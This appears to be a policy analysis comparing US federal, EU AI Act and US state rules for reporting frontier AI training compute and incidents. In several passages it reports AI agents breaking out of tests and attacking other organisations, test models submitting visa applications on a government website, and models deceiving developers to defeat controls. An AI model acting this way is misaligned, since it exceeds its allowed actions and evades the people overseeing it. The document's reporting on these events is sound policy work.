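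The quarterly reporting system never took effect. A November 2024 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is labeled "not finalized", and a rule-tracking service still showed no final version in February 2026. No formal withdrawal is known. A proposed rule isn't binding, so no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. The January 2024 survey is the only mandatory data collection known to have resulted from the order's reporting section.

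The government doesn't appear to have explained publicly what happened to the answers. The Act's confidentiality rules did not depend on the order, so competitors and the public still can't read the answers, but it isn't clear whether officials still consult them or even know where they are. They are also less useful now, because they describe companies' activities and plans in early 2024.

The power to conduct surveys outlived the order because it comes from Congress, but it can also expire. Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the survey power is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that tracks federal spending, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. During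 the lapse, BIS presumably could not have launched a compulsory survey of any industry, even if the president had wanted one.

Since then, Congress has extended the Act by a few months at a time. The law that ended the gap extended it only to 30 January 2026. The annual defence act, passed in December 2025, moved the expiry date to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft of the next stopgap law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move it to 11 December 2026. The trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the Act among the laws that the bill would extend. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

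Government funding and several other laws expire on the same day in December. *Beyond The Midterms* (Legal 500, 2026) says Congress may pass a large year-end package or postpone the hardest decisions again, perhaps to January or March 2027. It does not rule out a partial shutdown. The Act has usually survived such deadlines, so a long lapse is unlikely, but a system of quarterly filings would have had to operate through this uncertainty.

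BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America files its item on the survey under the Defense Production Act. If BIS can survey that many manufacturers, it could also survey a few dozen AI companies, and for now it seems to lack only an instruction to do so.

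### Federal requests return in 2026

The Trump administration first returned to AI reporting to limit what the states could demand. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, the White House (2025) told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would override conflicting state laws. The order itself imposed no reporting duty.

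On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

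An earlier outline had allowed 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Washington Technology read the two points together as a sign that the administration wanted to see advanced models without creating a formal approval process. Biden's reporting section had not required approval either, so the larger change was that developers could now decline to take part.

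In late September, the heads of several AI companies signed the White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that they committed to police themselves and that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might look at a company's computing records, but none of the reported commitments requires a company to tell the government how much compute it uses or where.

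On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its mandate includes reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (cases where users get round a model's safeguards) and other failures (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Within two weeks, its leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). They told the news site Axios that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the report specified no sanctions and no way of monitoring compliance.

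This probably did not create a legal duty. Stan, citing a White House account carried by Bloomberg, writes that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. In an interview on 17 October, Clayton used a recent incident to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force would not need to consider this if reporting were already mandatory. Companies may still comply, since few would want to antagonize a task force whose leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official.

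The four federal measures that asked something of AI companies compare as follows:

| Measure | Who reports or gives access | What sets it off | When the government learns | Compulsory | Asks about compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, with the BIS draft of 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | Size of a training run or cluster | Up to six months before a run | Yes, although the quarterly filings never began | Yes |
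| June 2026 order | Developers who choose to take part | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | No |
| September 2026 accord | Companies that signed | Nothing in particular, since the commitments are continuous | Unclear | No | Not in the commitments reported |
| October 2026 statement | AI companies generally | An incident | After the incident | Described as a duty, with no stated penalty | No |

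Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned of a large model while the developer was still planning it. Under the June 2026 order, it may see the model when it is nearly ready, and under the October statement it hears after something has gone wrong. This later notice weakens monitoring. Officials who learn of a model a month before release can no longer find out in advance where the developer will train it, and they get no information about clusters.

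The 2026 approach does have advantages. Biden's order gave officials the developer's own account of its tests, whereas the June order lets them examine the model itself, which is evidence the company doesn't control. Selecting models by what they can do also avoids much of Sara Hooker's objection to compute thresholds. And a compute registry would not have revealed the incident that Clayton cited. Between May and August, test models from the AI company Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department learned of it from Anthropic.

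The government could do both, but the 2026 requests don't build on the 2023 reporting system. The June order gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and involves Commerce mainly through NIST. BIS, which sent the only compulsory survey, has no named role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build the new incident-reporting system, according to Stan. If he wanted to add questions about hardware, he could start from the BIS draft, which already has definitions, deadlines and a procedure for incomplete answers.

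The Force may yet recommend using the Defense Production Act again. Townhall reports that the Force's recommendations may include responses under authorities the government already has, and the Act's survey power could make some reports compulsory without a new statute. If it used that power, the administration would have to defend the same broad reading of national defence that critics attacked in Biden's order. If the Force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, its recommendations are due by 12 February 2027, two months after the survey power is next set to expire.

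## Notifying a model to the European Commission

The European Union put its reporting duty into legislation, so no single official can revoke it. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act require companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of their most capable general-purpose models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore it. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

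The duty falls on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. American and Chinese companies have the same duty as European ones, and must also appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there.

Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure capabilities before the model exists, so the Act presumes a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies another company's systemic-risk model heavily enough to become the provider of the new version (normally by using more than a third of the original model's training compute) must also notify the Commission of that version.

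### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training, so if the two weeks ran only from that point, the notice could arrive on day 17 of a 60-day run.

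The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) bring the deadline forward. Developers plan a large run and set aside chips for it in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks from making it to notify the Commission. If the developer in the example settles its plan and estimate on 10 January for a run that starts on 1 March, its notice is due by 24 January, five weeks before training starts. A developer that settles them the day before training can still file almost two weeks into the run.

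A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to file, but the Commission expects it to keep track of its compute. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and decide six months later to use another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the two-week notification period begins when the developer can foresee this, even if the extra training will take months.

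The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's reading on advance notice is fairly well supported, because the Act's preamble notes that providers allocate their compute early and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold.

The notification can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The developer in the example would report 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used the hardware method, its explanation would probably give the number and type of chips and how long they would run. If it used the architecture method, it could give the number of parameters and training tokens instead, without mentioning hardware. The guidelines do not call for the location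 or ownership of the chips in either case.

The notification can also become outdated. Because later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model, several products built from one pre-training run would apparently need only one notification. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require another if a model's compute later grows from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The provider must update its technical documentation, but the AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks.

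Companies that on 2 August 2025 had finished, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The later deadline applies to Meta's Llama 3 405B, which came out in 2024 and is well above the threshold.

### Arguing for an exception

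A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class, but it must supply the evidence. The most promising argument is that the model won't be among the most advanced despite its training compute. Before training, the provider has no test results to show, so the Commission accepts forecasts, such as scaling analyses that extrapolate from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. A provider that contests its classification may therefore tell the Commission much more than one that accepts it.

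The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exception. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a filter that blocks requests for that help doesn't qualify the model for an exception, although the provider can count the filter towards its duty to reduce the risk.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider has to meet all the obligations in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

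The Commission says "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will therefore have a better case in 2027 than it would have had in 2025.

The Act also lets providers ask the Commission to reassess a model, but only if the Commission designated it on the basis of its capabilities or impact. Providers can ask from six months after the designation and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 contains no equivalent for a model that entered the class because of its compute. On the face of the text, such a model could stay in the class long after others have overtaken it, unless its provider finds another legal route.

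### Models that nobody notified

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The obligations then apply from when the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size and number of users. This power partly answers the objection that compute is a poor guide to danger, because the Commission can still designate a small but highly capable model.

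To use either power, the Commission has to know that the model exists. It has no register of large clusters to compare with the notifications. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure whistleblower tool, which people who work with model providers can use to report violations, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build products on a model. An engineer who knows that a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP could tell the AI Office. But the Office can't rely on getting tips, and a missing notification might go unnoticed until someone who knows about it reports it.

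### What the documentation records

The notification is one of several documents a provider must prepare, and they differ in what they record and who can read them. The technical documentation is the most informative about compute. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used.

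| Document | What it must record about compute | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Estimated total FLOP and the method of estimation | The Commission |
| Technical documentation | Training compute, training time and energy consumption | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No training compute figure | Those companies |
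| Summary of training content | Nothing, since it describes the data | The public |
| List of systemic-risk models | Nothing beyond which models are in the class | The public, once the Commission publishes it |

The energy figures may be hard to compare. In the example run, 100,000 H100s at their rated 700 watts would use about 100 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. Sastry and colleagues' estimate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips implies about 180 gigawatt-hours for the same run, excluding cooling. Two honest providers could therefore report very different figures, depending on which equipment they count. The Commission could reduce the problem by setting a common method, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists energy reporting among the subjects that the Commission has made a lower priority. The EU has a separate database of data-centre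 energy use, but it covers buildings rather than individual models.

Providers don't need this documentation for open models below the systemic-risk class if they release them under a free and open-source licence, publish the parameters and don't charge for them. Anyone can download such a model and count its parameters, but the provider does not have to document for the authorities how much compute it used. The EU's records could therefore contain little information about compute for open models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, including any just under the higher threshold.

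According to the law firm Steptoe, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to sending the AI Office a safety and security report before they release a systemic-risk model, and to keeping the report up to date. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code. These reports cover risks and safeguards, so they are probably more useful for judging a model than for tracing where the company trained it.

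### The public list and the number of notifications

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026, 16 months after the duty began. The number of notifications it has received is also unclear. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions the duty to notify in its answer about what would change in August 2026. That answer says the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, but gives no number.

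The closest public figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she says that the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The number of notified models may differ, because one company may have several models in the class, or may have received questions without having notified any. Still, the AI Office evidently has a working idea of which companies have models in the class. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special obligations, which the Office could hardly have sent without first identifying those providers.

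The list's absence matters because outsiders could use it to help with checking. A researcher who estimated that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train could see whether it was listed, and a company could see whether the model it was about to modify was in the class. Trade secrets can justify omitting some details, but they probably don't justify withholding every model's name, especially for models that their developers advertise as the best in the world.

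### The review of the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, states that the Commission "shall adopt" such acts. That sounds like an instruction, but the guidelines describe a power to adjust the thresholds so they keep reflecting the state of the art.

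The Commission began preparing before the notification duty took effect. From September 2024 to June 2025, its in-house research service, the JRC, ran a pool of experts on how to categorise models, and one of the six resulting reports is about compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

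According to LexisNexis, an internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. No new figure is known to have followed, so the threshold still seems to be 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, and the review, which the Commission has confirmed, is apparently unfinished.

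The delay is understandable, because a higher threshold would release some companies from safety obligations just as the AI Office begins to enforce them. The same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. If the Commission raises the compute threshold without improving those criteria, it will rely more on case-by-case designation to cover capable models below the threshold, without having done much to make designation easier.

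### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had to comply but the Commission couldn't punish them if they didn't. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- request documents and other information;
- evaluate a model, with access to it;
- require a provider to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it;
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

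For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal meetings in which it asks how a provider assesses and reduces risks, and to use its formal powers if the meetings aren't enough.

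The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably a mistake, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on 26 August. Borak writes that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is consistent with Virkkunen's figures of about ten companies asked about safety and about 20 asked about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

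The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. In Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission calls them a step before any formal investigation. The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, monitor them after release and arrange independent evaluations. Virkkunen says the Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out such evaluations. None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute, clusters or cloud providers.

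It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq, explaining the rules for AI systems (the products that companies build from models), says that nobody has to answer a simple request, but a company can be fined for a misleading reply. Yet Mondaq also calls the August requests legally binding, and says that a model provider that ignores one risks the full fine of €15 million or 3 percent. Ignoring a request would be unwise, since the Commission could open formal proceedings.

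### What the 2026 amendments changed

The same summer, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) summarises the main changes. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

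The duty to notify survived the Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, which marks the passages the Omnibus changed, marks none in Article 52. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, likewise found that the high-risk delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over model providers.

One change may help with verification. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect companies' premises and interview people, which the Omnibus presumably added, since the original Act had no such article. The power applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including products that a company builds on its own model, but not to models themselves. An inspector investigating a chatbot might find records of how the company trained the underlying model, but the Office couldn't inspect a company just to check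 a compute figure.

### How far the duty reaches

The European duty applies to models placed on the European market, so large amounts of computing can happen without triggering it. Suppose a company in Ireland owns 100,000 chips and rents them to a developer. The owner doesn't have to notify the Commission or tell it who the customer is. If the developer sells the finished model only in Asia, the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission either. If the developer trains the model in Texas and sells it in Europe, the Commission receives a notification but doesn't necessarily learn where the model was trained.

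The duty to notify is less clear for models that a company only uses internally. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps its developer do research could meet neither condition. A developer that hasn't decided whether to release a model in Europe might also argue that it isn't yet a provider and has no duty to give advance notice. The Commission would probably disagree if a release was likely, but a company can keep its plans vague for a long time.

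The compute figure also rests on the provider's own calculation, with the 30 percent margin that the guidelines allow. The Commission's power to evaluate models doesn't help much, because testing what a model can do doesn't reveal how many operations went into it. The Commission could demand the records behind an estimate, but those also come from the provider. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks for experts on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. If evaluators can work inside the companies, they may see enough of the training to notice a badly wrong figure.

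The AI Office also needs enough people to read what it receives. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel has 60 members, but they are advisers and first met only in 2026. With tens of models passing the threshold and every provider that contests its classification entitled to a reasoned decision, paperwork could easily take up the time the Office needs for checking.

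Even so, the EU still has things the United States lost in January 2025, including a permanent office with the legal power to demand answers. Companies that want to sell in the EU must report their compute to the Commission even if their own government doesn't require it. Ending this duty would take a new law that both the European Parliament and the member states' governments accept. That gives companies a much better reason than an executive order did to spend money on a proper system for recording their training compute.

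Legislation can still change quickly when the institutions agree. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law less than eight months later, in time to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply in August 2026. Legislators left the notification duty alone, perhaps because it is cheap and affects few companies. Its scope is less secure, because the Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and two of the largest member states have already asked it to.

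## Registering developers by statute: US states and Congress

The federal duty to report large training runs ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but state laws still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has applied to developers above that threshold since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at about the same time. These laws require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and New York will also keep a registry of the largest companies. Whether a developer has to file depends on compute, but the filings that the California and New York laws describe don't include how much computing a model took, where it happened or which chips were used.

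### How the threshold reached the states

California lawmakers had taken up the same threshold while the federal order was still in force. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on models above 10^26 operations. Critics complained that officials couldn't add other measures to the threshold as the technology changed. They feared that the bill would come to cover routine development and miss smaller models with worrying abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

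SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold but imposed lighter duties. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. The lighter duties weaken the critics' complaint, because a company over the threshold now has to publish and report rather than prove that its model is safe.

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A smaller model also counted if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling it from a larger one.

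The distillation clause would have covered models that fall below a plain compute threshold. The 100-billion-parameter student model in the earlier example took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 4.2 million H100-hours, or $8 million at an assumed $2 an hour. At that cost, New York would have treated it as a frontier model.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final Act uses California's thresholds. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than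 10^26 operations, and the developer's revenue determines whether the heavier duties apply. The student model would apparently fall outside that definition. The amendments removed the bill's partial coverage of distillation, but they let companies apply the same rule in New York and California.

Revenue is also a worse guide than spending to who does large-scale computing. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, or $140 million at the same assumed price. A new laboratory with a billion dollars from investors could pay for several such runs before it sold anything. It would be a frontier developer under both laws, but its revenue would be too low for it to have to register in New York or send either state regular summaries of its risks.

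### What developers have to file

A developer comes under both laws when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The developer in the 100,000-chip example is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of its run, not the 29th. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties, as set out in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and in the National Law Review guide to the New York law, are:

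| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers |
| Public safety framework | Large developers, with a review every year | Large developers, with a review every year |
| Public report on a new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
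| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers, every three months | Large developers, within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

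The two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The quarterly summaries may be the most useful of these filings for an authority tracking what developers are doing. They cover models that a company uses internally, including unreleased ones, which the European duty to notify may not apply to. The first New York summaries, for January to March 2027, should be due by 30 April, unless a company agrees a different schedule with the office.

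A summary of risks can't substitute for a record of computing, though, because a company could double the chips it devotes to an internal model and still report the same conclusions as it did the quarter before.

Illinois has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers. An auditor could examine how a company calculated that it was above or below the threshold. Whether auditors do this will depend on how Illinois defines the audit's scope, because they can check that a company follows its own safety framework without counting computing operations.

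In both California and New York, the civil penalties in the table apply to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents but faces no equivalent fine for failing to do so. Because of this gap and the revenue test for registration, the states have little power over a well-funded new developer that sells nothing yet.

### New York's registry

SB 53 does not require developers to register, so California has no list of the companies that should be reporting. New York's registry gives the state such a list for large developers. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and the companies must register by 1 January.

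The legal basis is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces. It requires a disclosure statement with:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its owners, under rules that differ between private and listed companies;
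- a main contact for official inquiries and two substitutes, with their details.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. A listed company must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Few large listed companies have a majority owner, so most will leave that part of the statement empty. The private companies' lists could be more informative and may show, for instance, where a cloud company owns part of a developer that rents its chips.

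The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Starting a new training run changes none of the listed items, so the developer in the example could finish its 2 × 10^26 run in March 2027 and complete another ten times as large a year later without updating its statement.

DIGIT will publish the list of registered developers without the contact details. The published list will show only that each company counts as a frontier developer and has more than $500 million in revenue. Outside researchers could still use it to check whether a company they believe to be over the threshold has registered.

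The statute lets the office require more than these items. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", in the form the office prescribes, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. New York could therefore collect each model's estimated training compute, or the location of the clusters that trained it, without new legislation. Companies would probably challenge a long list of technical questions as beyond the purpose of an identity filing. A single compute figure would be easier to defend, because it determines whether the Act applies.

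Developers should have that figure available. National Law Review advises companies to write a coverage memorandum that records their computing assumptions and how they classified their models. As in California, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the compute total. Companies that follow the advice will each hold an up-to-date internal estimate of the compute used in their largest training runs, with the reasoning behind it. The state's investigators could presumably demand the memorandum in a dispute over coverage.

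### Who runs the registry and who enforces it

DIGIT is very new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the portal opened 50 days later. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by evaluating advanced models and reviewing companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae.

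The office's funding is better protected than its small staff might suggest. Large developers must cover the cost of running the Act, each paying a share that the department sets, so a legislature would save little by closing the office. But this gives the companies a direct financial reason to want the office small, and only a handful of them may be sharing the cost.

According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the public can also report a suspected incident to DIGIT. These reports give the office information that developers don't control, though outsiders are more likely to notice a harmful incident than an undeclared training run.

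A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The statute sets a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid assessments. The same daily penalty applies if a company fails to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it, compared with a European maximum of 3 percent.

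Section 1428 also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The section gives the office no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete statement and pays its share, so registration remains an administrative step, although the ban slightly resembles a licence, which critics of registries fear.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The unit can seek the larger penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own safety framework. A developer that falsely claims to be below the threshold might therefore risk much more than $1,000 a day, since it would probably have skipped those duties too. The unit would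 still need a reason to doubt the claim, and neither the registry nor the quarterly summaries are designed to provide one.

### The first year of SB 53

The public still has little evidence about what companies have filed in California. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month. Under the statute, the Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed until 2027.

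The most substantial study of the law so far, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. Ziosi wrote it with twelve co-authors, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. It examines each component of the law and weighs the choices California faces in implementing it, but it doesn't measure whether companies have complied.

It starts from what the group calls an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. To address this, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows public bodies to verify it. Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who both co-wrote the study, had already emphasised this in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), which presented the law as a blueprint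 for producing evidence.

A year on, Ziosi and her co-authors find that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They consider three choices to be among the most lasting: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

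One of the study's writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. All three did their work on the study before they moved. Their moves show that regulators, companies and supposedly independent reviewers all recruit from the same small pool of people, though this doesn't discredit the recommendations.

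The recommendation on incidents is based on how the law defines a "critical safety incident". The term includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls. If a test agent broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, unless the agent had deceived it or the damage was enormous. Several of the attacks in the summer of 2026 may have been of this sort.

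A separate panel of experts appointed by Newsom reached a similar conclusion. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the panel's recommendations of 18 November, which include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. California is already setting up a registry of AI auditors under another law, AB 1405, but the state would still have no official list of AI developers.

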